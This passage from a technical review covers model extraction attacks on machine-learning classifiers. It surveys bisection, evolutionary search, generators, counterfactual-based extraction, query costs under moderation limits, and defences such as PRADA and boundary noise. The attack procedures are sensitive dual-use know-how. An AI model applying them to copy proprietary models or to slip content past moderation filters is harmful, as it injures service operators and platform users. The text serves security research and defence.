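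Line search lost its advantage when there were more classes. On models with several classes separated by flat boundaries, it did no better than random points, while adaptive retraining still did best. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the searches were spread across too many boundaries. A model with ten classes can have 45 boundaries, one for each pair of classes, so 100 boundary points would give about two for each.

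With neural networks, line search and adaptive retraining gave little benefit over random points at any budget the researchers tried. With 100 queries for each of the target's parameters, or 108,200 on average, the surrogates matched the target on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of uniformly random ones. The networks were very small, with around a thousand parameters, and such large query budgets left little room for improvement. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that methods that work on flat boundaries will also work on curved ones.

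Line search also requires inputs that the attacker can vary continuously. If a service accepts a category such as a person's occupation and converts it into numbers itself, the attacker cannot query a midpoint between two occupations, so Lowd and Meek's attack fails. Adaptive retraining worked about as well as before on the linear models, because it needs only valid inputs for which the surrogate's prediction is uncertain.

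### A cheaper search on kernel machines

A kernel support vector machine, or kernel machine, classifies an input by its similarity to a set of stored examples $x_i$. Its score is

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i) + b,$$

where $K$ measures similarity and the sign of the score gives the class. The boundary can curve, so Lowd and Meek's attack doesn't apply to the most common kernel.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues changed how adaptive retraining picks its queries. In each round, their attacker generates random points, computes the surrogate's score for each, and queries the target only on the point whose score is closest to zero. The attacker then retrains the surrogate and repeats the process. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the original method as using line search, with one query for each bisection step. This doesn't quite match the description by Tramèr and colleagues, who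 treat line search on the target as a separate strategy. The new method searches only the surrogate and uses one query per round.

The table shows their comparison on four datasets.

| Dataset | Original method: queries | Accuracy | New method: queries | Accuracy | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% | 11 |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% | 9 |
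| Adult (census incomes) | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% | 227 |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% | 5 |

The reported reduction in queries is 5- to 224-fold. On three of the four datasets, however, the new surrogate was 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate, and the original method might also have reached that lower accuracy with far fewer queries. On Adult, the new method used fewer queries and was more accurate. But a target that can be copied to 98.2% accuracy with 48 queries must be easy to copy, so most of the 10,901 queries in the original attack were probably unnecessary. The experiment also compares querying in batches with retraining after every answer, and retraining that often helps any method that relies on the surrogate.

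### Bisection on a surrogate for brain signals

Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, combined bisection with constructed queries. Their targets were neural networks that classify electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. The attacker starts with a few hundred recordings, has the target label them, and trains a surrogate. Each new query then takes three steps:

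1. The attacker picks two recordings with different labels and bisects the segment between them. The surrogate labels every midpoint.
2. The attacker generates a random signal, removes the part that points along the segment, and scales the rest to a fixed length.
3. The attacker adds this sideways step to the last midpoint and sends the result to the target.

The method therefore queries the target only once, at the end, and the ten or more halvings use no queries. The sideways step keeps the queries from bunching up where a few segments cross the boundary. The bisection finds the surrogate's boundary, although Jiang and colleagues say that their queries are close to the target's. The sideways step may also move a query away from the surrogate's boundary. In a space with many dimensions, a random step moves a point very little towards or away from a flat boundary, but a curved boundary may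 bend away from the point. The researchers chose the length of the step so that the constructed signals would be about as strong as real ones.

They compared bisection with a version of Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian step. Both attacks added 400 queries to a starting set of 400 labelled recordings. The researchers tested all 27 combinations of three datasets, three targets and three surrogates. Since some classes were rare, the fairest measure is the target's balanced accuracy on adversarial examples, which gives each class equal weight. Bisection lowered it further than the Jacobian step in 24 combinations, and the average difference across all 27 was 2.9 percentage points. The researchers highlight a 13-point improvement in one combination, but that is in ordinary accuracy, and the improvement in balanced accuracy was less than 5 points.

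The saving in queries could be larger. When the target and surrogate both used the EEGNet network on one of the datasets, about 3,000 queries with bisection did as much damage as 6,200 with the Jacobian step. Bisection adjusts its step length to the surrogate's boundary, while the Jacobian step has a fixed length, so this comparison supports aiming at the surrogate's boundary but doesn't show whether finding the target's boundary helps.

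### An evolutionary search with soft labels

Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, search the target directly. Their attack, Boundary Aware Model-extraction (BAM), needs no images to start from and no surrogate until the search is over. It borrows from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly keep the best members of a population and make altered copies of them. The attack runs as follows:

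1. Start with a population of $N$ inputs made of random noise.
2. Send the whole population to the target and record the probabilities it returns.
3. Give each input $x$ the fitness $-\max_c f_c(x)$, where $f_c(x)$ is the target's probability for class $c$, and select the $k$ inputs with the highest fitness.
4. Make a new population of $N$ inputs by adding random noise to copies of the selected ones.
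5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of generations, then train the surrogate on every input queried and its answer.

The fitness is highest when the target's top probability is lowest. It is the least-confidence score from uncertainty sampling, computed with the target's probabilities instead of the surrogate's. To add the noise in step 4, the attacker first computes $w_i$, the difference between the highest and lowest values of each feature $i$ in the current population. Each copy becomes $x + \gamma z$, where $\gamma = 0.1$ and $z_i$ is a random number between $-w_i$ and $w_i$. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know in advance how large a change is sensible.

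The population keeps moving after it reaches the boundary between two classes. Suppose there are three classes and the target gives an input the probabilities (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), for a fitness of −0.90. Copies with a slightly lower top probability survive, and after some generations the population reaches inputs such as (0.50, 0.50, 0.00), which lie on the boundary between the first two classes and have a fitness of −0.50. An input with probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) has a fitness of −0.34, so selection favours moving along the boundary towards inputs where a third class ties with the other two. With ten classes, the search can continue until all ten probabilities are near 0.1 or until random changes no longer improve the fitness.

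Biton Dor and Mirsky consider this drift helpful because the population traces out the boundaries as it moves. The drift is also a drawback for an attacker who wants adversarial examples, because a photograph usually crosses into a second class long before it reaches a point where many classes tie, and the fitness function does not keep the search near photographs.

The researchers tested BAM on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of larger photographs of ten monkey species. They used $N = 20{,}000$ and $k = 6{,}000$ for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 30 and 40 generations respectively, and $N = 10{,}000$ and $k = 3{,}000$ for the monkey photographs, with 140 generations. BAM made 0.62, 0.82 and 1.41 million queries on the three datasets, while Black-Box Ripper, the strongest earlier attack they tested, made between 86 and 604 million.

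They made adversarial examples with projected gradient descent, an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by at most about 0.12. To test how much the boundary mattered, they also reversed the fitness function so that BAM searched for inputs on which the target was most confident, using the same number of queries. The table shows the transfer rates.

| Dataset | Black-Box Ripper | BAM, seeking high confidence | BAM, seeking low confidence |
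|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 44.0% | 74.6% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Monkey species | 49.7% | 48.2% | 68.7% |
| Average | 60.1% | 70.6% | 82.2% |

BAM raises the average transfer rate from 60% to 82%. About half of that gain remains when the fitness is reversed to make BAM avoid the boundary, so this half must come from other parts of the attack. Seeking low confidence adds the other half, 11.7 points on average but only 1.5 on CIFAR-10. It also raises surrogate accuracy by 12.4 points on Fashion-MNIST, 5.2 on the monkey images and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The reversed-fitness test is more informative than the comparison with other attacks because it changes only the direction of the search. But the test doesn't include a run with plain random noise, so it can't show how much either search improves on no search.

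The baselines also performed worse than in their own papers. DFME reached 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 million queries, and a reimplementation of CloudLeak reached 36%. The targets and surrogates differed from those in the original experiments, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to give little weight to the size of BAM's lead.

Mixing high-confidence queries with low-confidence ones near the boundary sometimes worked better than using boundary queries alone. On Fashion-MNIST, an even mix gave a transfer rate of 90.7% with roughly the same total number of queries. Biton Dor and Mirsky explain that a gradient attack starts from an ordinary image, on which the target is usually confident, and follows the surrogate's gradients to the boundary. If the surrogate has learned only from inputs near the boundary, its gradients may be wrong at the start of that path.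 On the monkey photographs, however, the mixture lowered the transfer rate to 43.6%, so the explanation doesn't cover every case.

High-confidence queries gave more accurate surrogates in the first few generations, but low-confidence queries did better later. After that, more generations didn't help because the search no longer found new parts of the boundary. The researchers suggest restarting from fresh noise whenever this happens.

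BAM can't run on hard labels because they don't include the top probability. Without it, an attacker can't tell which of two inputs in the same class is closer to the boundary, and so can't choose between them.

### A generator of near-boundary images

A surrogate can be a generator instead of a classifier. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, train a generator to produce realistic images near the target's decision boundary, then use those images as adversarial examples. They reason that a classifier trained on few of the target's answers will misplace the boundary, while an attacker only needs images just on the wrong side of it.

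The generator takes random numbers $z$ and a class $y$ and returns an image $G(z, y)$. Four pressures shape its training. A second network, trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, pushes it towards realism. Another term rewards images that a classifier assigns to class $y$. A third draws them towards the nearest other class, using the gap

$$\max_{j \neq y} \log S_j(x) - \log S_y(x),$$

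which is zero on the boundary of the classifier $S$. The last term spreads the images of each class along its boundaries with all the other classes, so that they don't gather at one of them.

The classifier $S$ in these terms is an ordinary surrogate. The attacker can't compute the target's gradients, so the method sends generated images to the target, trains $S$ to imitate its answers, and uses $S$ to train the generator. Moraffah and Liu measure closeness to the boundary on $S$, although they describe the result as the distribution of images near the target's boundary. If $S$ misplaces that boundary, the generator learns the wrong region. Unlike BAM, the method works when the target returns only hard labels, because $S$ supplies the probabilities.

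To alter a particular photograph, the attacker adjusts $z$ for each wrong class $y$ to minimise the distance between the generated image $G(z, y)$ and the photograph, then takes the closest result over all classes. The attack succeeds only if the difference is small enough. Moraffah and Liu count this procedure as one step, compared with hundreds for the other attacks, but finding the best $z$ is itself an optimisation.

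The researchers allowed every method a million queries. The table shows how the share of successful attacks on a VGG-16 classifier of CIFAR-10 images rose as they added terms to the generator's training. In the second row, the generator also learns to imitate adversarial examples made on $S$.

| Training of the generator | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and class only | 62.2% | 54.6% |
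| With adversarial examples | 67.9% | 58.1% |
| With closeness to the boundary | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| With spread across classes | 92.3% | 88.9% |

Closeness to the boundary added the most, 18.5 points with soft labels and 24.1 with hard ones. Projected gradient descent on a classifier trained with the same generator's images had success rates of 73.9% and 75.7%. Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian method reached only about 18% on this target.

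BAM uses boundary inputs to train a classifier, and its transfer rate shows whether those inputs improved the classifier. Moraffah and Liu's figures instead measure the success of a generator whose boundary images are themselves the adversarial examples. That generator could succeed more often without any classifier having learned the boundary better. The difference may not matter to an attacker, but it makes the generator's success weaker evidence about which queries most improve a surrogate.

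### Counterfactual explanations

Some services reveal boundary points, so an attacker doesn't have to search for them. For example, when a bank's model refuses a loan, the bank may tell the applicant that an income 2,000 dollars higher would have changed the decision. This is called a counterfactual explanation. Ideally, it gives the input nearest to the applicant's that the model labels differently.

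The nearest input that the target labels differently lies at the boundary or just past it. If it lay deeper inside the other class, it could be moved slightly closer to the original input without changing its label, so it would not be the nearest. A single counterfactual therefore replaces a whole bisection. For example, on the line from 0 to 1 with the target's boundary at 0.3, an attacker who queries 0.8 and asks for a counterfactual gets a point just below 0.3.

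With ordinary straight-line distance, the answer also shows which way the boundary faces, because the shortest path to a smooth surface meets it at a right angle. Suppose a linear model's boundary is $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 12$ and the attacker queries (4, 3). The answer is the nearest boundary point, (2.56, 1.08). The displacement, (1.44, 1.92), is proportional to the weights (3, 4), so the attacker can calculate the entire boundary from one answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that a single counterfactual of this kind recovers all the parameters of a linear classifier, whatever the number of features.

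Counterfactuals reveal less under other measures of distance. If the service adds up the changes to all the features, the smallest change alters only the feature with the largest weight. The counterfactual for (4, 3) is then (4, 0), which lies on the boundary but doesn't reveal its slope. If the service counts only the largest change to any feature, the counterfactual changes every feature by the same amount and reveals only the signs of the weights. With either measure, an attacker needs $p + 1$ independent counterfactuals for a model with $p$ features.

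A service can also return a robust counterfactual, which lies some distance past the boundary so that a small change won't reverse the new decision. The attacker then needs extra ordinary queries, but *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a small number of well-chosen queries still recovers the exact parameters. For curved boundaries, the paper cites work by Dissanayake and Dutta, who use straight-line counterfactuals to approximate a convex boundary with flat pieces. Each counterfactual supplies one piece, which touches the boundary at that point.

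Simply adding counterfactuals to the training set can make the surrogate worse. On the line, a surrogate trained on labelled points at 0.2 and 0.8 has its boundary at 0.5. A counterfactual for 0.8 adds a point labelled A just below 0.3. The surrogate's boundary then moves to 0.55, halfway between the nearest points with different labels, which is further from the target's boundary at 0.3. DualCF, one of the attacks reviewed in *SoK*, avoids this by also requesting a counterfactual of the counterfactual. This second point lies just above 0.3 and is labelled B, so the surrogate's boundary moves to 0.3.

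The same review describes an attack by Aïvodji and colleagues on a classifier of census incomes. With 1,000 queries, it produced a surrogate that agreed with the target on about 93% of inputs, although the attacker knew only each feature's individual distribution. Khouna and colleagues used counterfactuals to recover exact copies of decision trees and random forests, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older attack. *SoK* also warns that one request for an explanation can make the server evaluate its model many times. This doesn't affect an attacker who pays per request, but a comparison of methods should specify whether it counts requests or model evaluations.

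### Random queries, ActiveThief and counterfactuals compared

Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, studies what a two-class service reveals when it sometimes declines to answer, for instance by sending a case to human review. The service abstains either on a random share $\bar\alpha$ of queries or only on inputs within a distance $\delta$ of the boundary. Abstaining near the boundary stops an attacker who already knows the boundary from getting an input accepted just inside it. In Gaikwad's simulations, this attacker always succeeded against random abstention and never against abstention near the boundary.

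Against an attacker who wants to learn the boundary, the second rule backfires, because every refusal reveals that the boundary is close. Gaikwad's theorem for this rule covers targets whose boundary crosses each of $d$ known lines once, in a way that determines the model, with $\delta$ no larger than about the error $\varepsilon$ that the attacker will accept. The attacker bisects each line. A label halves the remaining stretch as usual, and a refusal ends the search on that line, since the boundary must be within $\delta$. The attack needs on the order of

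$$d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

queries. Under random abstention, the corresponding number is

$$\frac{d \, \theta(\varepsilon) \log(1/\varepsilon)}{1 - \bar\alpha},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\theta$ is the disagreement coefficient. For linear targets and well-behaved inputs, $\theta$ is a constant and the two formulas grow at the same rate. In the worst case $\theta$ is about $1/\varepsilon$, so an attacker who wants an error of 1% would need roughly 100 times as many queries under random abstention.

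This worst-case gap is less well supported than the rest of the theorem. The proof uses models that differ only on $d$ rare inputs and assumes that a query is unlikely to land on one of them. This holds if the attacker draws queries from the service's normal traffic. But an attacker who can construct inputs could send those $d$ inputs directly, which Gaikwad's own definitions allow.

Gaikwad treats counterfactuals as a more informative signal of the same kind as refusals, and used them in place of refusals in the experiments. The targets and surrogates were logistic regressions. On an income dataset with 68 features, Gaikwad compared random queries, ActiveThief's uncertainty-based selection, and random queries that each returned a counterfactual. The table gives the share of held-out inputs on which the surrogate and target disagreed, averaged over 20 runs.

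| Queries | Random, labels only | ActiveThief, labels only | Random, with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 36.9% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.006% |

ActiveThief did slightly worse than random choice with five queries, about the same with 50, and better with more. Its error was a quarter of the random surrogate's after 1,000 queries and a twenty-fifth after 5,000. The benefit was much larger than against image classifiers, as one would expect when the boundary is flat and the surrogate can match it exactly. Counterfactuals reduced the error by a further factor of three at 200 queries and six at 1,000.

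Even so, this attacker used the counterfactuals inefficiently. The target was linear and each counterfactual was the exact nearest point in straight-line distance, so the attacker could have calculated the target's boundary from the first one. Instead, the attacker trained on them as ordinary labelled examples, and after 50 queries the surrogate was still wrong on 9.5% of inputs. The table therefore measures how much counterfactuals help standard retraining and understates how much an attacker could learn from them.

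Gaikwad also reports that counterfactuals reduced the queries needed to reach a 2% error by a factor of 5 to 200 across seven datasets. The baseline is random queries, since Gaikwad reports ActiveThief results only for the income data. Some of these factors may be too high. Gaikwad gives a factor of more than 25 for the income data, but interpolating between the errors in the table suggests that random querying needs about 1,200 queries and counterfactuals need about 190, a factor of about six.

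None of the seven targets had a curved boundary or more than two classes. Gaikwad also tested synthetic curved boundaries made with radial basis functions, which common kernel machines use. For these boundaries, the number of queries grew roughly as $d/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ instead of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% therefore requires about ten times as many queries, rather than twice as many under the logarithmic formula. For targets with several classes, a refusal indicates that a boundary is near but not which one, and Gaikwad leaves open whether the advantage remains.

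## What boundary queries cost

Most of the comparisons so far give every query the same weight. In practice, an attacker pays a fee for each query, waits for rate limits to reset, uses computing time to choose inputs and retrain the surrogate, and risks attracting the operator's attention. Some queries also contribute very little to the surrogate's training.

### Fees, waiting and computation

The table shows the cost of several attacks at $0.0001 a query, the Amazon price that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used in 2019. The last column shows how long each attack would take at 2,400 queries a day, which is Twitter's daily limit on posts according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). In the fourth attack, described in *SoK*, Miura and colleagues trained a generator using gradients that the target returned as explanations. Their surrogate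 reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Queries | Fee | Time at 2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian steps on MetaMind's digit classifier | 6,400 | $0.64 | 3 days |
| ActiveThief, largest budget | 30,000 | $3 | 13 days |
| BAM on Fashion-MNIST | 620,000 | $62 | 8 months |
| Generator with gradient explanations, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 million | $250 | 3 years |
| DFME on CIFAR-10 | 20 million | $2,000 | 23 years |

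At ten times this price, BAM's queries would still cost only $620, but those of an attack like DFME would cost $20,000. A social network's posting limit would rule out everything below the second row, though a paid prediction service may allow much faster use. At ten queries a second, 20 million queries take 23 days.

Experiments on small images took little computation. When Juuti and colleagues ran the original Jacobian attack with 102,400 queries, querying and training took 4.5 minutes, excluding network delays. Tuning the surrogate's training greatly improved transfer and required no extra queries, but it raised the time to 26 minutes.

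Ranking candidates takes more computation. With ActiveThief's largest budget, DFAL runs an adversarial attack on every remaining photograph in each of ten rounds, which adds up to about 800,000 attacks on the surrogate to choose 21,000 queries.

The query count also includes queries that do little to improve the surrogate, such as ActiveThief's validation queries, the queries MAZE uses to train its generator, and the last few steps of each bisection.

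An attack of up to about 100,000 queries on a paid service usually requires only a small fee and little computation. The main constraint is then whether the operator notices the attack and how they respond.

### When some answers cost more than others

A flat price is realistic for a paid prediction service. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a commercial detector of sexual images that expects customers to send such images and charges the same for all of them. But if a social network uses a similar detector to filter uploads, each image it flags counts against the user who posted it. Debenedetti and colleagues write the attacker's total cost as

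$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

To estimate the two costs, they looked at published moderation rules. Meta restricts an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but lets users upload 1,000 photographs to a single album. They concluded that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The estimate is rough, partly because they had to guess that Twitter suspends accounts after 5 to 10 violations.

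Bisection is expensive when flagged queries cost more, because about half of its midpoints fall on the flagged side. Ten halvings cost 10 units if every query costs one unit, but about 5,010 on average if each flagged query costs an extra 1,000.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the expected cost of bisection as proportional to $c^\star \log(1/\tau)$, where $c^\star$ is the relative cost of a flagged query and $\tau$ is the precision of the search. In the paper's example, if X (formerly Twitter) suspends an account after ten violations and half of the attacker's posts are violations, the account lasts for about 20 posts.

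Attacks on a single image have the same problem. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of them against an ImageNet classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier returned the class the attacker wanted to escape. Between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged, with the highest share for the Boundary Attack. Counting only flagged queries also changes how the attacks compare. The OPT attack used 2.1 times as many queries as the Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many flagged ones.

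A surrogate also needs examples from both sides of the boundary, so some of the attacker's queries will be violations that can be flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues point this out but don't measure how many flagged queries the training takes. If half of the 6,400 queries in the MetaMind attack had been violations, there would have been 3,200, which is 320 times the ten that bring a 30-day restriction from Meta. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that flagged queries can trigger rate limits, block lists and human review, and that a few hundred are more than enough to alert defenders. A platform with these defenses would stop the attacker long before the query fee became prohibitive.

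### Detecting an attack from the distances between queries

An operator can also look for suspicious patterns in a client's queries, regardless of the model's answers. Juuti and colleagues designed a detector, PRADA, which relies on the fact that distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution. They expected distances between an honest client's queries to follow it too, but not those between an attacker's. For example, the original Jacobian steps all have about the same length, so many distances cluster around one value.

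PRADA keeps a separate record for each client:

1. When the target assigns a new query to a class, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest query it has stored from the same client and class.
2. It adds this distance to the client's list. It stores the query itself only if the distance isn't unusually small, which saves memory.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside the extreme ones and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality to the rest.
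4. It raises an alarm if the test score $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$.

The score is

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

where $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar d$ is the average, and the constants $a_i$ come from the values that a normal distribution would produce. A score near 1 means that the distances look normal.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA against four attacks. The table shows how many queries each attack made before the first alarm.

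| Target and threshold | Line search | Jacobian steps | Modified Jacobian steps | Random colour changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 | 0.1%, leaving out one kind of client |

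Most alarms came soon after the attack began to construct its queries. The attackers started with 100 digit images, 430 traffic signs or, for line search, 5,000 random images. Blocking the client at the first alarm would leave the attacker with a surrogate trained on little more than these starting images. This would do more to prevent adversarial examples than to prevent copying. For digits, such a surrogate reached 82.9% agreement when the researchers tuned its training, but only 6.5% of its adversarial examples produced the specific wrong class the attacker wanted, compared with 39.3% after the full attack.

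The false-alarm percentages are the share of 50-query blocks with an alarm, not the share of clients. The researchers simulated 30 honest clients, each sending 6,000 queries, or 120 blocks. At 0.6%, a client would average 0.7 blocks with an alarm, if alarms were equally common for all clients. A third of the simulated clients sent random pixels, which few real customers would do.

The last row leaves out a realistic client, a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The car sends groups of very similar images, with large jumps between groups. The researchers simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 photographs. The sequences caused many false alarms at a threshold of 0.94, the only threshold at which PRADA detected all four attacks on traffic signs. The researchers conclude that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting and that operators must choose the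 threshold for each service.

Storing the queries took 1 to 2 MB for each honest client of the digit classifier and about 30 MB for each client of the traffic-sign classifier. Larger images would take more space. About 3,000 uncompressed colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels would take up 450 MB.

Juuti and colleagues describe two other detectors that use the query history, both designed for decision trees. One records how much of the input space a client has explored, and the other measures how close the queries come to class boundaries. The researchers point out that an honest client may also explore a large area. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) adds that the first detector assumes honest inputs resemble the training data.

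Debenedetti and colleagues mention two detectors that monitor sequences of queries for attacks on a single image. These attacks stand out because they send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of the same image. An honest client who submits video frames could look similar, as the car did to PRADA.

After an alarm, the operator can block the client or, as Juuti and colleagues suggest, return the second or third most likely class. These wrong answers may ruin the surrogate without alerting the attacker. But if the alarm was false, an honest customer receives wrong answers without knowing they are wrong.

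### Noise and coarser answers near the boundary

An operator can also make boundary queries less informative for everyone, without trying to identify attackers. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposes a boundary differentially private layer for two-class targets. The layer sometimes reverses the target's answers to queries inside a zone that the operator defines around the boundary, and leaves answers outside the zone unchanged.

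*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) gives the probability of reversal as

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sqrt{e^{2t}-1}}{2+2e^t},$$

where a smaller $t$ means more noise. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on mushroom and census data, $t$ was 0.01. The *Framework* paper states a probability of 0.48 for this setting, but the formula gives 0.46. Each answer then carries at most about 0.004 of a bit.

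The formula also limits what an attacker can learn from two answers. Two queries in the zone are $e^t$ times as likely to receive the same answer if both inputs are on the same side of the boundary as if they are on opposite sides. With $t = 0.01$, the ratio is only 1.01, so an attacker who sees matching answers learns almost nothing about whether the inputs are on the same side.

Suppose an attacker uses bisection on the line from 0 to 1 to find the target's boundary, which is at 0.3. Between 0.26 and 0.34, the target's answers are nearly random. The queries at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 get correct answers, so the attacker learns that the boundary is between 0.25 and 0.375. The next query, at 0.3125, gets a nearly random answer. Unlike with the refusals that Gaikwad studied, the attacker can't tell from this answer that the boundary is close.

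The harm to honest users depends on how many of their inputs fall in the zone. Suppose 5% do, and the target is normally right about 60% of those. With a reversal probability of 0.46, it is right about 51% of them, and its overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. But the noise reverses the answers to 2.3% of all queries. If the classifier decides on loans, those applicants get a different decision because of the defence, and the fall in accuracy reflects little of that harm.

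*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) makes a similar case for adding noise only near the boundary. Changing hard labels takes heavy noise, which would badly damage accuracy if added to every answer. But the operator first has to find the region near the boundary. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) notes that this is difficult for deep networks, whose boundaries have no simple formula, and that the layer can fail to protect a model unless the server also caches its answers.

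With the noise, an attacker seems to need more queries but can still copy the model, as in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' tests with noisy halfspaces. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism* describes the effect of Zheng and colleagues' layer as very significant, but reports that the extraction rate in their experiments could still approach 90% with many queries.

A simpler defense is to return coarser answers, for example by hiding probabilities. Juuti and colleagues tested this on surrogates trained with 50 digit images per class. Replacing soft labels with hard ones lowered the transfer rate from 65% to 48% and changed agreement by at most 3 points. On traffic signs, transfer changed by at most 4 points. Hiding probabilities also prevents honest customers from seeing whether two classes were nearly tied. Zhao and colleagues describe this trade-off between protection and service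 quality as a general problem for prediction services.

### Do ordinary users stay away from the boundary?

Noise near the decision boundary has little effect on honest users only if they rarely query there. In *CITED*, Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that attackers tend to query near the boundary, while "benign users predominantly operate in high-confidence regions."

CITED is a method for proving that a graph neural network is a copy of another model, the target. The target's owner selects nodes near its decision boundary and keeps them as a secret signature. To test a suspected copy, the owner runs it on these nodes and compares its outputs with the target's. Independently trained models should differ from the target there, while a surrogate trained on boundary queries should have learned the same answers.

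Shen and colleagues tested this with 15 surrogates and 15 independent models on each of seven datasets. With one type of network, every surrogate matched the target's internal representations more closely than every independent model did. When they paired each surrogate with each independent model and compared only predicted labels, the surrogate was the closer match in 76% to 99.9% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The protected target's accuracy was always within four points of the best accuracy achieved with four other defences, but the comparison didn't include a target explicitly left undefended.

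These results don't test the assumption about users, because the researchers built half of it into their simulated attacker and didn't examine the other half. The attacker draws 20% of its queries from the nodes the target is least certain about and the rest at random. The researchers didn't try an attacker that queries only at random, so the signature might work just as well without deliberate boundary queries. They also didn't measure real user traffic.

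Ordinary inputs can be ambiguous, like a handwritten digit between a 4 and a 9 or a loan applicant who just misses the required income, and customers may prefer to consult a classifier about difficult cases. Some attackers also send ordinary images. ActiveThief used only natural photographs as queries, and choosing them at random lowered the surrogate's agreement with the target by only 1.8 points compared with the best selection rules.

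The assumption also doesn't specify which model's boundary it refers to. An operator can measure how close a query is to the target's boundary, but many attackers choose queries near the surrogate's boundary. Early in an attack, these queries may be far from the zone the operator monitors. Bisection on the target fits the assumption better, since seven of the ten queries in the earlier example fall inside that zone.

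How well a detector works depends heavily on what honest customers send. Suppose 20% of an attacker's queries fall in the zone, compared with 5% of a typical customer's, and the operator raises an alarm when at least 13 of a client's 100 queries do. If queries are independent, this catches about 97% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.15% of typical customers. But if one client in 1,000 is an attacker, about three in five alarms are false. A customer who specialises in difficult cases, with 15% of queries in the zone, would trigger an alarm about three times in four. Operators who have kept logs of past queries could check these proportions for their own services.

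## Measuring how far a learned boundary has moved

A query is useful only if its answer improves the surrogate. A researcher can measure the effect of one answer by training one surrogate on the answers collected so far and another with that answer added, then comparing their decision boundaries. Nobody can map a whole boundary in hundreds of dimensions, so every comparison relies on a sample of points, and different samples can give very different results. Training also adds noise, because two training runs on the same answers usually produce different boundaries.

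### Labels that change on a reference set

The simplest measure is churn, the share of inputs in a reference set to which the two surrogates assign different classes. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) uses the term for predictions that change when someone retrains a network with minor changes or none. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, so two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time differ on at most 20% of inputs. An attacker can measure churn without querying the target, because it compares only the two surrogates.

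The result depends heavily on the reference set. The query at 0.5 moved the surrogate's boundary from 0.5 to 0.35 on the line from 0 to 1. Ordinary inputs lie only between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1, so none of their labels change. If the reference inputs are spread evenly over the whole line, 15% of the labels change. If they are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, where the surrogate used to disagree with the target, 75% of the labels change.

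Trained networks differ in the same way. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates on the same labels, and these disagreed roughly six times as often on random pixels as on test images. For an attacker who wants adversarial examples, a sensible reference set would include points along the paths from ordinary images to their altered versions, because the surrogate's boundary has to be accurate there.

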